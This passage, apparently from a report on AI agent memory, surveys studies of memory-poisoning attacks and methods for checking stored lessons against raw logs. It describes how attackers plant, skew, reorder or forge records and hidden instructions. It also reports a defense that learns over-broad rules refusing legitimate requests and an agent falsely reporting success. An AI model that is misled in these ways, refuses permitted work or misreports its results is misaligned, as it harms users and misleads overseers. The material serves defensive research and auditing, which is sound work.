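An attacker may not need to invent anything. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, compared five ways of interfering with a store, using 1,016 pairs of clean and manipulated histories. In one scenario, a help-desk agent has to decide whether to merge two support tickets. It should merge them if the customer account and order number match and otherwise keep them separate. An attacker who wants it to merge everything could interfere in any of these ways:

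- **False content:** write the bad rule directly into the store.
- **False evidence:** add forged reports of successful merges between tickets that didn't match, and let the model draw its own rule.
- **Skewed contexts:** supply true reports that make merging look right in more situations than it is. A merge of unmatched tickets may really have worked once, by luck.
- **Selective retention:** influence which true records the store keeps. A typical case had nine records, of which the store kept four.
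- **Changed order:** leave all the true records in place but change the order in which the model reads them as it updates its rule.

The researchers counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without memory and with the clean history. The table shows how often manipulation led to the attacker's answer on those questions, for three of the six models.

| What the attacker changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
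|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 20.4% | 31.7% | 90.6% |
| Evidence | 19.1% | 66.2% | 78.5% |
| Contexts | 46.9% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| Retention | 52.4% | 68.9% | 84.3% |
| Order | 37.1% | 56.8% | 95.1% |

Claude Sonnet 5 resisted false content and forged evidence fairly well, but a selection of true records misled it about half the time. The rows use different cases, so small differences between them don't mean much. The attacker in the study had full control over each change, so the results can't show how easily someone could make these changes in a working system.

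In further tests, the models could read the whole pool of records instead of only the attacker's selection. DeepSeek V4 Flash's share of correct answers rose from 28.8% to 96.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 47.6% to 93.7%. The larger pool also gave the models more evidence, which may explain part of the gain.

The effect of order depended on how the model updated its memory. When it revised its rule after each record, the manipulated order succeeded 53.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 33.5% with Claude. When it read the same records together, in the same order, these rates fell to 0% and 1.7%. Consolidating the records in one pass also worked better in the earlier puzzle experiments, which involved no attack. A store that deletes old records or updates its rules after every task can end up with the same unbalanced evidence by accident.

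Keeping records separate instead of consolidating them made order irrelevant in all 209 cases tested, but attacks using forged evidence still succeeded 50.2% of the time.

### Real runs and real failures

Zhang and colleagues' own attack starts from successful runs that have passed a check. The attacker can't alter these runs, but can choose which ones the agent learns from and attach notes crediting their success to a habit that worked in those runs but fails elsewhere. A model then turns this habit into a general procedure. With 15 selected runs, the attack succeeded between 17.9% and 95.7% of the time, depending on the task and learning system.

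In one of these settings, accuracy on a test of logical inference fell from 94% to 24%. It was 96% when the researchers removed the notes, and also when they kept the notes but didn't organize the runs to reinforce one another. Even when a log proves that a run succeeded, the reason given in the note may be wrong.

An attacker can also use a real failure against an agent. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) studied a defense called SED, in which a model reads logs of harmful runs and writes security rules to prevent similar harm. They hid an instruction in material that an agent would read, and the agent followed it by adding an outsider to a private chat channel. SED correctly classified the run as harmful, but it tended to write an overly broad rule that treated adding people as dangerous in itself.

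The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people before this episode (five requests in each of ten repetitions), but only 18 afterwards. It still did every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 further attempts. Testing only whether the new rule stopped the attack would have missed the drop in completed legitimate requests.

The same thing happened without an attacker when SED's judge misclassified legitimate behavior as harmful. But three other recent models ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no failure to learn from.

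### An authentic record can teach the wrong lesson

Srivastava and He propose, but didn't test, having an agent sign each record after a run that passes a check. A digital signature is a code computed from the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's owner signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. An agent that accepted only signed records would reject the ten planted shortcuts, provided the attacker couldn't get at the secret key.

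Signatures wouldn't stop the other attacks if the agent signs whatever its own learning process produces. In the attack by Wang and colleagues, the agent itself writes the over-general rule. Zhang and colleagues leave the runs untouched, and SED writes its own rules from genuine logs. If an attacker only reorders or deletes true records, the remaining signatures stay valid, though a tamper-evident log could reveal the deletions.

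*MutMem* (2026), which describes a signed memory system, acknowledges that a "false claim can be correctly signed". A true record can also become outdated. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which is still authentic after someone cancels the booking.

The invoice agent's lesson, "CSV export fails on large tables", would pass any check of this kind because the agent wrote it, nobody altered it, and it comes from a real run in which an export failed. Someone still has to compare the lesson with the log to notice that the log contains nothing about table size.

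### Defenses with measured results

The table shows how several defenses changed attack success. The attacks differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defenses. The last two rows come from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), in which Motwani planted false facts and instructions in documents read by a simulated office assistant.

| Defense | Attack | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
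| A model screens inputs and memories for harm and errors | OEP, math | 59% | 40% |
| The agent looks for more cases before writing a rule | OEP, math | 59% | 37% |
| Several agents debate the rule | OEP, math | 59% | 29% |
| Software sets aside records that disagree with the others | MemForm average, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% | 51% |
| The model sees a label for each record's source | Planted documents, six models | 2–93% | 0–67% |
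| Software enforces the same labels | Planted documents, six models | 2–93% | 0–5% |

Content screening helps most when the planted text is visibly harmful. In a test by Wang and colleagues, it cut the success rate of MemoryGraft's attack from 53% to 5%, but their own attack contains little that looks wrong.

The defense that compares records with one another set aside 46% of the clean records and only 18% of the manipulated ones in the cases with skewed contexts. Pan and colleagues suggest that this happens because manipulated records can agree perfectly with one another, while honest ones vary. For a similar reason, an agreement filter rejected corrections in the earlier experiment with mostly false stores.

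Source labels had the largest effect. When software enforced them, an agent couldn't act on information from an outside document until the user had confirmed it. Motwani found that with this restriction, even when nobody had planted anything, each model handled only 86% of requests correctly without consulting the user, compared with between 89% and 100% with no defense.

Labels that the model could see but the software didn't enforce sometimes caused a larger drop. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share fell from 100% to 70%, partly because consolidation merged the user's own statements with outside ones and marked the result as untrusted. A label is also useful only if it stays attached when the text is rewritten. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that a model's summary of planted text is a genuine summary, so no one can tell from the wording alone where it came from.

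Attackers may also forge a record's source. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), four planted records were enough for 75% of attacks to succeed when the memory system had no defense. When the system took each record's source into account, it stopped every attack, even with fifteen planted records. But up to 30% of attacks succeeded when the attacker made the records look as if the agent had written them.

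Motwani's system trusts whatever the user says. It would therefore probably accept the experiences planted by Wang and colleagues, whose attacker is a user.

Other defenses test how a lesson affects the agent. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, rerun a task from the same starting point, both with a stored experience and with a version whose advice has been neutralized. They use the differences in the results to train a smaller model to predict which experiences are risky, and another model repairs those before the agent sees them. They report that this protects agents against corrupted experience.

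Noor and Jiang test each new security rule on eight legitimate requests similar to the attack. If the rule would block them, a model gets up to two chances to narrow it. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, the model narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. Showing the model a similar but harmless run while it wrote the rule helped about as much. Both methods reduced wrongful refusals substantially but didn't eliminate them. Both need examples of behavior that should remain allowed, which a store containing only failures lacks.

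## Checking a lesson against the run it came from

Two systems from late 2026 compare a stored record with its source at different times. WikiTrace lets an agent open the raw log while it works on a new task. DerivAudit tests a record right after a model writes it, before any agent relies on it.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a system that keeps three linked layers for each past run. The bottom layer is the unchanged raw log. The middle layer is a model-written summary that explains why the run succeeded or failed. The top layer holds up to three lessons, each with a sentence or two of advice, a note on when it applies, and the number of its source run. The model that writes the summary and lessons is told only whether the run succeeded, so its explanation of a failure is a guess. The system never merges, edits or deletes a lesson. This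 prevents drift, but the agent has to deal with duplicates and contradictions itself.

At the start of a new task, the agent receives every lesson and a list of the three most similar past runs. It can search the summaries and logs as read-only files. The researchers instruct it to go back to the source run in four situations:

- The lesson leaves out a detail the agent needs, such as the exact format of a command.
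- The lesson came from a failed run.
- Two lessons disagree.
- An action has just failed.

The instructions also include a warning that explanations of failed runs are often wrong and that "only the raw turns are certain". The invoice agent's lesson, "CSV export fails on large tables", came from a failed run, so an agent following these instructions would go back to log 0412, which doesn't record the table's size.

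### A wrong rule about a lamp

In one case from the study, ExpeL wrote a rule for ALFWorld, the simulated home. According to the rule, a task to examine an object under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, "either on the surface or in your hand". One of the runs ExpeL drew the rule from contradicts it. The lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil lying next to it, but the run continued until the agent picked up the pencil on turn 8.

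Another agent later had to look at a vase under a lamp. It followed the rule, switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished. It failed, although it had solved the same task in all three attempts without memory.

Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures of this kind, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had always solved without memory. The failures came from five memory systems, including WikiTrace itself. A model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the point where the two diverged, and chose a cause.

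| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong record | 70 |
| It applied a sound record to a task the record didn't cover | 41 |
| It misread or stretched a sound record | 45 |
| It followed a sound record but ignored a better one | 28 |
| No link to any record | 171 |

The first four causes account for 52% of the failures. Checking a lesson against its source run is most likely to reveal the first two, which make up 31%. Almost half the failures had no apparent link to memory. A model assigned these labels by reading the agents' stated reasoning, which may not be what led to their decisions.

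### Gain and Regression

An average score can hide such failures, because new successes elsewhere make up for them. Lee and colleagues therefore measure losses and gains separately. They run the agent three times on each task without memory and treat the majority result as its usual one. Then they calculate two rates:

Gain = successes with memory ÷ attempts with memory at tasks the agent usually fails

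Regression = failures with memory ÷ attempts with memory at tasks the agent usually solves

Suppose the invoice agent has ten tasks, of which it usually solves six, and tries each one once with two different stores.

| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, of the 4 it usually fails | 3 | 1 |
| Failed, of the 6 it usually solves | 2 | 0 |
| Gain | 3 ÷ 4 = 75% | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% |
| Regression | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% | 0 ÷ 6 = 0% |
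| Total solved | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Both stores raise the total from six to seven, but someone who relies on the agent for the six tasks it could already do would much prefer store B.

If the agent usually solves a share *s* of its tasks, the share it solves with memory is

*s* × (1 − Regression) + (1 − *s*) × Gain

A small Regression matters more when an agent is already good. For an agent that usually solves 90% of its tasks, a Regression of 5% cancels out a Gain of 45%.

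The researchers tested an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting in Minecraft and customer service. Its average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Three earlier systems, adapted to the same test, scored between 80.3 and 81.7. Most of WikiTrace's 10.7-point gain over no memory came from the lessons, which added 7.5 points, rather than from the links to their sources.

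Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Of the 649 tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed about 39 in each round of testing with the lessons alone and about 26 with WikiTrace. The published percentages differ slightly from 39/649 and 26/649 because they give each set of tasks equal weight. With a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the average score on three sets of tasks rose from 90.9 with the lessons alone to 92.7 with WikiTrace.

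### Failing again by chance

A Regression of 4.5% doesn't mean that memory caused the agent to fail 4.5% of the tasks it could otherwise solve. The researchers ran the agent three more times without memory and scored these runs the same way. It failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solves, even though nothing had changed.

One success doesn't guarantee the next, as with the 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of solving it in at least two of three runs, which counts as usually solving it. The next attempt still has a 10% chance of failing. Gain has the same problem. A task that the agent solves 40% of the time has about a 65% chance of counting as one it usually fails, and the next attempt then has a 40% chance of looking like an improvement.

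With the lessons alone, the agent failed 6.5% of the tasks that used to work, compared with 9.7% in the control reruns without lessons. The 6.5% is therefore not evidence that the lessons broke those tasks. Regression in the three earlier systems was about the same as in the control or higher. Only the Gain above the control's can be credited to memory, and this was 35 percentage points for WikiTrace, 27 for the lessons alone, and 7 to 14 for the earlier systems.

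Records may cause failures even when Regression is below the control. The model that classified the failures linked 28 of WikiTrace's 46 failures to a record the agent had followed. Memory still probably prevented more failures than it caused.

Luck had a similar effect in *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming tasks. The study selected 133 tasks that an agent had failed in at least two of three attempts without memory. In fresh attempts, still without memory, the agent solved 35.3% of them. So a memory system that solved a third of these tasks would have added nothing. The best result from the five memory systems tested in detail was 42.6%.

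### Whether the agent looks

The links in WikiTrace are useful only if the agent follows them. In the three text-based simulated worlds, the agent opened a summary or log in 22% of its runs on the easiest tasks and 44% on the hardest. Looking back helped most when a failed action or a doubtful lesson prompted it. In those cases the agent scored 10.4 points higher than one with the lessons alone, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing was wrong. According to a panel of models, what the agent found changed its plan in 43% of cases and led it to revise a lesson in 24%, though the models agreed only moderately on this question.

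WikiTrace also had an advantage of 0.6 to 12.4 points in runs where the agent opened no files and so couldn't have learned anything from the logs. The agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons in these runs, perhaps because of the warning about failed runs, which the agents with the lessons alone didn't get. The difference of 3.2 points in the main results therefore reflects both the links and the instructions that came with them. Giving both groups the same warning would show how much the logs contribute.

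Lessons from failures were valuable but risky. On the crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone raised scores more than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both worked best. But with only the lessons from failed runs and no links, Regression was 9.3% on the crafting tasks and 9.4% on the science tasks. Links reduced it to 7.1% on the crafting tasks but only to 8.9% on the science tasks.

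In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent with links to past runs opened the successful run, saw that the method had worked, and completed the task. The agent without links followed the wrong lesson and failed.

An agent that can check only a few sources may choose the wrong ones. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two. One memory reported that a discount had made customers less likely to stay and advised against using it again. Looking up that memory's source would have shown the agents that a newer record had withdrawn the advice. They looked it up only about one time in five, and about three times in four they made the decision that fitted the outdated advice.

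When Nakayashiki used one of the two lookups on this memory, the number of decisions that fitted the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Nakayashiki calls a link to a source "a promise of auditability, not an audit". The intervention relied on knowing in advance which memory was out of date, but in a similar test, a general rule to first check memories that limit a possible action worked about as well. The agents also chose the right source 88.7% of the time when they could check four of the six. The rule matters for failure records because many of them are prohibitions, like the advice about the discount.

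Chen and colleagues found the same lack of checking in coding agents. They read failed runs on tasks that the agent had always solved without memory, and found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the mistake. The agents tended to treat a past solution as the answer without checking whether it fitted the current task. Most often they applied an old fix to the wrong part of a program, in many cases after finding the right file.

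### Splitting a record into claims

DerivAudit, described in *Memory Is a Derivation*, is meant to catch errors before they reach an agent. It tests whether a record follows from the history available when a model wrote it. The test splits the record into separate claims, including any connections between them, and the record passes only if the history supports every claim.

One real record from the study reads "Tim has been learning to play the violin for about four months". In the conversation, Tim mentions that he is learning the violin. Someone also asks how long he has been playing the piano again, and he answers that it has been about four months. The record could be split like this:

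| Claim | Supported by the conversation? |
|---|---|
| Tim is learning the violin | Yes |
| Tim has been playing an instrument for about four months | Yes |
| That instrument is the violin | No, it is the piano |

The invoice agent's reflection, "The export failed because the invoice table was too large for the CSV format", contains at least three claims: that the export failed, that the table was large, and that its size caused the failure. The log supports only the claim that the export failed.

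The researchers tested 400 records that models had written from two collections of conversations. They judged each record first using only the passages its writer had cited, then again with up to 12 more from earlier in the history. The cited passages did not adequately support about 187 records. The added passages supported about 112 of these (60%), so those records were sound but their citations were incomplete. The rest, 17% of the records in one collection and 21% in the other, remained unsupported. The search may have missed relevant passages, so a few of these could also be sound.

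Models produced these labels, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with them 96% of the time. Deleting every record whose own citations don't support it is risky, because in this sample it would have removed more good records than bad ones.

### Model checkers let most errors through

Someone who runs an agent can't label every record this carefully, so the researchers tested three smaller models as automatic checkers. They used 391 records with clear labels, of which 78 were unsupported or contradicted by the history. The table shows how many of those 78 each model approved.

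| What the checker received | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited passages | 84.6% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| The wider history | 80.8% | 76.9% | 89.7% |
| The wider history and a list of the record's claims | 76.9% | 59.0% | 88.5% |

The checkers approved between 59% and almost 90% of the bad records. The wider history helped them recognize good records with incomplete citations, but it also led Gemma and Llama to approve more bad ones. With the most detailed check, Qwen approved 91% of the good records and 77% of the bad ones. Keeping only the records it approved would reduce the share of bad ones from 20% to only about 17%. Gemma's best result would lower it to about 14%. Larger models may do better.

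False records are hard to catch partly because they can consist mostly of true statements. In a controlled test, Qwen approved 88% of false records when the evidence contained the true statements behind them, but only 10% when the researchers replaced those statements with irrelevant text of the same length. Similarly, if an agent's log mentions both a large table and a timeout, a checker could approve the record "It timed out because the table was large" even if the table's size didn't cause the timeout.

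More detailed checks can find such errors, but they also reject good records. The researchers built another set of 512 records to compare methods. When Qwen checked each simple claim separately, it caught only 16.5% of the unsupported connections, because the individual claims were often true. Another method, which turned each record into questions about who did what, raised this to 39.2%, but Qwen then accepted only 56.4% of the good records that needed evidence from several passages. With the same method, Gemma caught 97.5% of the unsupported connections but accepted just 20.5% of those good records.

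When every claim in a record has to pass, even a small error rate can make a checker reject many good records. If a checker recognizes each true claim 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept a good record with five claims 77% of the time and one with ten claims 60% of the time. The researchers tested this by adding four true claims to the checklist without changing the record. Qwen's acceptance rate barely changed, but Llama's fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%.

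This test may exaggerate the problem. The added claims came from other records of the same conversation, but the passages shown to the checker stayed the same. If those passages didn't support the new claims, "no" was a reasonable answer.

### Four rounds of rewriting

The researchers also followed records through repeated rewriting and looked for two kinds of error. A timing error changes when something happened. A certainty error turns a plan or possibility into a fact, or the reverse. In one real record, Sharon Brown's hope of founding a sports academy became a statement that she was already building it.

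| | Gemma: first version | Gemma: fourth round | Qwen: first version | Qwen: fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing errors | 8.4% | 69.7% | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Certainty errors | 15.8% | 78.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Rewriting may not have caused all of the differences between rounds, because the set of records, the number of passages they cited and the writing settings also changed. The records also came from conversations, not failed tasks.

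Failure records contain the same kinds of detail, though. The careful version of the invoice agent's note included a date and the words "Cause unknown", and a rewrite could easily drop either one. Software could restore the date from the log, but restoring the doubt about the cause is harder because someone has to judge how well the log supports the explanation. Checking the first version also can't catch errors that later rewrites add, so a system that keeps rewriting its records would have to check them each time.

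### Checking early or late

Checking a record when it is written happens once per version and protects every later task. But this check can't determine whether the record will suit those tasks, because nobody knows yet what they will be. An agent that looks back at the log while working on a task can judge this. For example, when the invoice agent has to export forty suppliers, it can see that log 0412 concerned a different table.

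Checking during a task has its own drawbacks. WikiTrace cost 17% more per task than using the lessons alone, and an agent may never open the log it needs. The system also puts every lesson into the agent's input, 141 of them in one published example. With a larger store, it would have to select lessons first, and the agent might never see the one that matters.

The two studies don't show which approach works better. Lee and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks but not how many of their lessons were true, and DerivAudit checked whether records were true to their source without testing whether agents could complete tasks with them.

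Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, propose a third kind of check, which uses the source run to test how a lesson affects the model. Their system, Anchor, returns to the decision that produced the lesson and compares the model's preferred actions with and without the lesson. Most of 2,785 lessons from ALFWorld barely changed those preferences. Some lessons from bad decisions made the model more likely to repeat those decisions.

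Anchor stores a lesson only if it changes the agent's preferences among actions enough and in the right direction. A lesson from a good decision has to make that action more likely, while a lesson from a bad one has to make it less likely or make another action the most likely. With the Qwen3.5-27B model, the agent completed 96.3% of the household tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best competing method. It also stored 41% fewer lessons than when it kept them all.

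A false lesson can still pass this test. Suppose the invoice agent returns to the moment after the timeout, when it gave up, and has these invented preferences:

| Next action | Without the lesson | With "CSV export fails on large tables. Export them one week at a time." |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | 70% | 30% |
| Try the same export again | 20% | 10% |
| Export one week at a time | 10% | 60% |

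Anchor measures the size of a change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical preferences and 1 bit for preferences with nothing in common. Here the divergence is about 0.21 bits, above the system's threshold of 0.12 for lessons from bad decisions. The lesson also makes giving up less likely, so Anchor would store it. But the explanation is false, and the lesson halves the chance of a simple retry, which would have worked.

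### When the log is accurate but out of date

Many claims about a past run can be checked against a full log of it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) studies agents that played puzzle games without instructions and kept notes on how the games worked. In one game, an agent wrote down a correct rule, replaced it with a wrong one, and later went back to the first. All three entries stayed in its notes, but it could compare them with a complete log of its moves. The agents also wrote some rules as programs and ran them against the log, so a mismatch could reveal a wrong rule without relying on a model's judgment.

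The log was no help when a rule was true in one level and false in the next. In another game, a control reversed direction between levels. Three runs carried the old direction into level 5, where it was wrong, and checking it against the level 4 log would only have confirmed it. Two of them solved the problem by rewriting their programs so that they had to supply the direction again for each level. The third changed the stored value, and the new value was wrong in level 6.

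The same thing can happen when software changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule meetings through a calendar service that listed participants in a field called "attendees". The researchers then renamed the field "guests" without announcing it. In one run, an agent that had used the service before kept using the old name, even though the description it was given contained the new one. The service accepted the request but ignored the field, and the agent reported success for a meeting without participants. The log of the agent's first meeting would have supported using "attendees", because that name was correct at the time.

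Other changes reversed the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation didn't explain these meanings, agents with no experience of the service succeeded 63% of the time, while agents with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time.

The researchers also tested instructions to check the documentation. When the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience succeeded 46% of the time without the instruction. Adding it to the system prompt, the general instructions that precede a conversation, lowered this to 29%, but putting it next to the request raised it to 99%. WikiTrace's instructions to look back are also in the system prompt, so moving them next to the request might get agents to open more logs. The comparison is inexact because the calendar agents followed the instruction on their first task and ignored it on the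 second, whereas WikiTrace's agents start each task fresh.

When documentation was incomplete, success stayed at 25% even with an instruction next to the request. Telling the agent to read back what the service had stored and fix any mismatch raised success to 69%, and to 91% when documentation was complete. Tasks done this way took more than twice as many model calls as tasks done with up-to-date experience. The invoice agent could do the same kind of check by opening the exported file and counting the rows.

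## An audit of a working agent's memory

An auditor can check a lesson against its source run only if both still exist and the auditor knows which run the lesson came from. Claude Managed Agents, a service on which Anthropic runs agents for other companies, keeps more of this material than many research systems do, so it is a useful case for working out how to audit the failure records of an agent in daily use.

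### The store and its history

Anthropic calls each run of a managed agent a session. A session starts with no knowledge of earlier ones, but a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to it. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a store is a collection of text documents that the agent sees as a folder. The agent reads and edits them with the same tools it uses for other files. Anthropic lists "prior mistakes" among the things a store can carry from one session to the next. The independent guide *Claude Managed Agents* dates the launch to 23 April 2026, and the feature was still in beta in November.

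Every change to a document creates a new version. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records the new text, the time, the kind of change, and the session, user or software key that made it. When an agent writes a note, the version therefore identifies the session, whose transcript is the raw log. To undo a change, a developer copies the text of an old version back into the document.

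If the invoice agent's note, "The export tool is unreliable", were in such a store, a developer could find the earlier wording about large tables and open the session in which the agent wrote it. Opening a memory also appears in the transcript as an ordinary tool action, so the developer could search for later sessions in which the agent read the note, such as the supplier task, and recheck any lessons drawn from them.

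The link leads to the session in which the text was written, which may not be the session in which the failure happened. Anthropic keeps every version of a document for at least 30 days and keeps recent versions of existing documents longer, but it may delete the rest. A developer who wants to compare versions over several months therefore has to export them. Transcripts of sessions on Anthropic's servers last until the customer deletes them, so a raw log can remain after the earlier versions of a note about it are gone.

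By default, an agent can write to any store it can read. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that an attacker could use a web page or a tool's output to plant text in a store, and that later sessions would trust it. The version history would help an investigator find the session where this happened, but it wouldn't mark the text as suspicious.

Restoring an old version also changes only the text. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between reversing a stored fact, a half-finished series of steps, and an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Anthropic's version history covers only the first.

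### Dreaming

In May 2026, Anthropic added a form of consolidation called dreaming, which it announced in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a model reads one store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds insights from the transcripts. The original store doesn't change, so a developer can compare the two and delete the new one. In the announcement, Anthropic also offers automatic updates, which presumably means using the new store without reviewing it.

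This design avoids two weaknesses of the systems in the puzzle experiments. A bad rewrite doesn't destroy the earlier notes, and the model can read the session logs as well as the notes an agent wrote about them. Given log 0412, it could notice that the log contains a single timeout and nothing about table size. But the developer chooses which sessions to include, and if log 0412 isn't among them, the model has only the note.

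Replacing an entry with the latest value makes sense for a customer's address but is riskier for a diagnosis, because a later guess can be worse than an earlier admission that nobody knows the cause. Developers can also give the model instructions, and Anthropic's example tells it to "ignore one-off debugging notes". That would probably remove a lesson based on one chance timeout, but it might also remove the only record of a rare, serious failure.

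Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe a link from each entry in the new store to the session that supports it. An auditor can see which sessions went into a dream, but might have to search 100 transcripts to find the source of one sentence. A developer could instruct the model to name a session in every entry. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes such links as "declared" and ranks them as the weakest kind, because a model can cite a source that doesn't support its claim. A session number recorded by software is more dependable, though it too shows only where a claim came from.

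Dreaming was still a research preview in November. On the sign-up page, *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic reserves the right to make incompatible changes with one week's notice, so an audit of one month's dreams may not apply to the next month's.

### Results without accuracy figures

Several customers report large benefits. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Rakuten credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less delay. Wisedocs reports that its document verification became 30% faster. The legal AI company Harvey found in its own tests that dreaming raised completion rates about sixfold. Since no rate can exceed 100%, Harvey's must have started at about 17% or lower.

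Anthropic doesn't publish the number of tasks behind these figures or describe what the customers compared. The figures also measure only usefulness. Harvey's agents remembered file-type workarounds and how particular tools behaved, and such lessons can help even if the explanations behind them are false.

Anthropic mentions internal benchmarks for memory but gives no results. Its announcements and documentation contain no figures for how many stored memories are true or how many errors a dream adds or removes. Zou's experiment with nightly rewriting used a model that can also run dreams but tested only recall of facts.

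For comparison, Wang and colleagues rated mem0, the memory product that turned remarks about Alice's promotion into flat statements. They found documented mechanisms for writing and retrieving memories, but only partial or indirect support for noticing outdated memories and checking memories against evidence. Mem0 exposed information relevant to conflicts between memories but didn't resolve them. They based the ratings on a 2025 paper, so the product may have improved since. They didn't rate Anthropic's service, which is documented as using the latest value when memories conflict.

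### What memory research covers

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works by the stages of memory they deal with. A work can count toward several stages.

| Stage | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

The researchers searched specifically for work on auditing, deletion and rollback, so these topics are probably even rarer in the field as a whole than among these 435 works. None of the 435 measured how well a system recovered after its memory was corrupted. But the share of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

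Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. In the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared, they found no protection of logs against later changes. None of the tests in their catalog covers the whole path from evidence through memory to an agent's answer and its effects, and none scores a repair. They chose the 71 works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed systems such as MutMem, which signs its records.

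### Six steps

An audit of failure records could go as follows:

1. Save the raw logs in a form that reveals later changes.
2. Draw a random sample of failure records.
3. Have people describe each failure from the log before they see the record.
4. Score the record on event, cause, scope and certainty.
5. Score later versions of the same records.
6. Remove selected records and run the affected tasks again.

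The random sample represents the store, but agents read some records more often than others, as the MemoryGraft test showed. An auditor of a managed agent can count how often each record appears in the transcripts, then report both the share of records that are wrong and the share of reads that involved a wrong record.

### A log that reveals changes

The first step can use a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

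code for entry *i* = hash(code for entry *i* − 1, text of entry *i*)

Here is a chain for the invoice agent's run, with invented four-character codes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Original code | Code after someone edits entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent calls the export tool | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. "Timeout after 30 s", edited to "table too large" | a940 | 3f02 |
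| 3. Agent ends the run | 51bd | c8e7 |

If someone edits, deletes, inserts or reorders entries, an auditor who recalculates the codes and compares the last one with a saved copy will detect the change. The auditor can't recover the original text from the codes, so there also has to be a backup.

The saved copy is essential because someone who controls the entire log can edit entry 2, recalculate every later code and produce a chain with no visible fault. So the log's owner has to deposit the latest code with an outside party at regular intervals, perhaps daily. Between deposits, someone could still alter or delete the newest entries.

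A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. Log 0412 would pass every check even though it omits the fact that the server was busy.

Anthropic stores a SHA-256 hash of the text of each memory version. Its documentation doesn't describe a chain that links the versions, or similar protection for transcripts. A customer who needs a chain could copy each transcript and version when it appears and chain the copies.

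### Reading the log first

In the third step, a rater reads the log and writes down what failed and why, or "cause unknown" if the cause isn't clear from the log. The rater sees the record only afterward, because a fluent explanation could lead people to find support for it in an ambiguous log.

When a managed agent saves a memory, the transcript includes the saved text, so a rater who receives the whole transcript will come across the record. Somebody has to remove those passages before the rater sees the transcript, along with any closing message in which the agent explains the failure. If a record draws on several runs, the rater needs the logs from all of them.

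Two people should rate each record independently. They will probably disagree on some records, as the experts did in the study by In and colleagues. If two careful readers of a log name different causes, and the agent recorded one of them without expressing any doubt, the agent was probably too confident.

The table shows how a rater might score four versions of the invoice agent's record against log 0412.

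| Record | Event | Cause | Scope | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The export failed because the invoice table was too large for the CSV format. | Correct | Unsupported | Fits one run | Too high |
| CSV export fails on large tables. Export them one week at a time. | One failure became a pattern | Unsupported | Too broad | Too high |
| The export tool is unreliable. Copy tables by hand. | Missing | Missing | Far too broad | Too high |
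| 3 April: one CSV export timed out after 30 seconds. Not retried. Cause unknown. See log 0412. | Correct | Marked as unknown | Fits one run | Fits |

The third version is the worst of the four because it would keep an agent away from the tool for every kind of export. An auditor who scored only causes would still rate it above the second, because it no longer names a false cause.

### How many records are wrong?

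Suppose raters examine 200 randomly chosen records and find that 30 of them make a claim the logs don't support. That is 15% of the sample. The share in the whole store could be somewhat different, and a common way to calculate a 95% interval for it is the Wilson formula:

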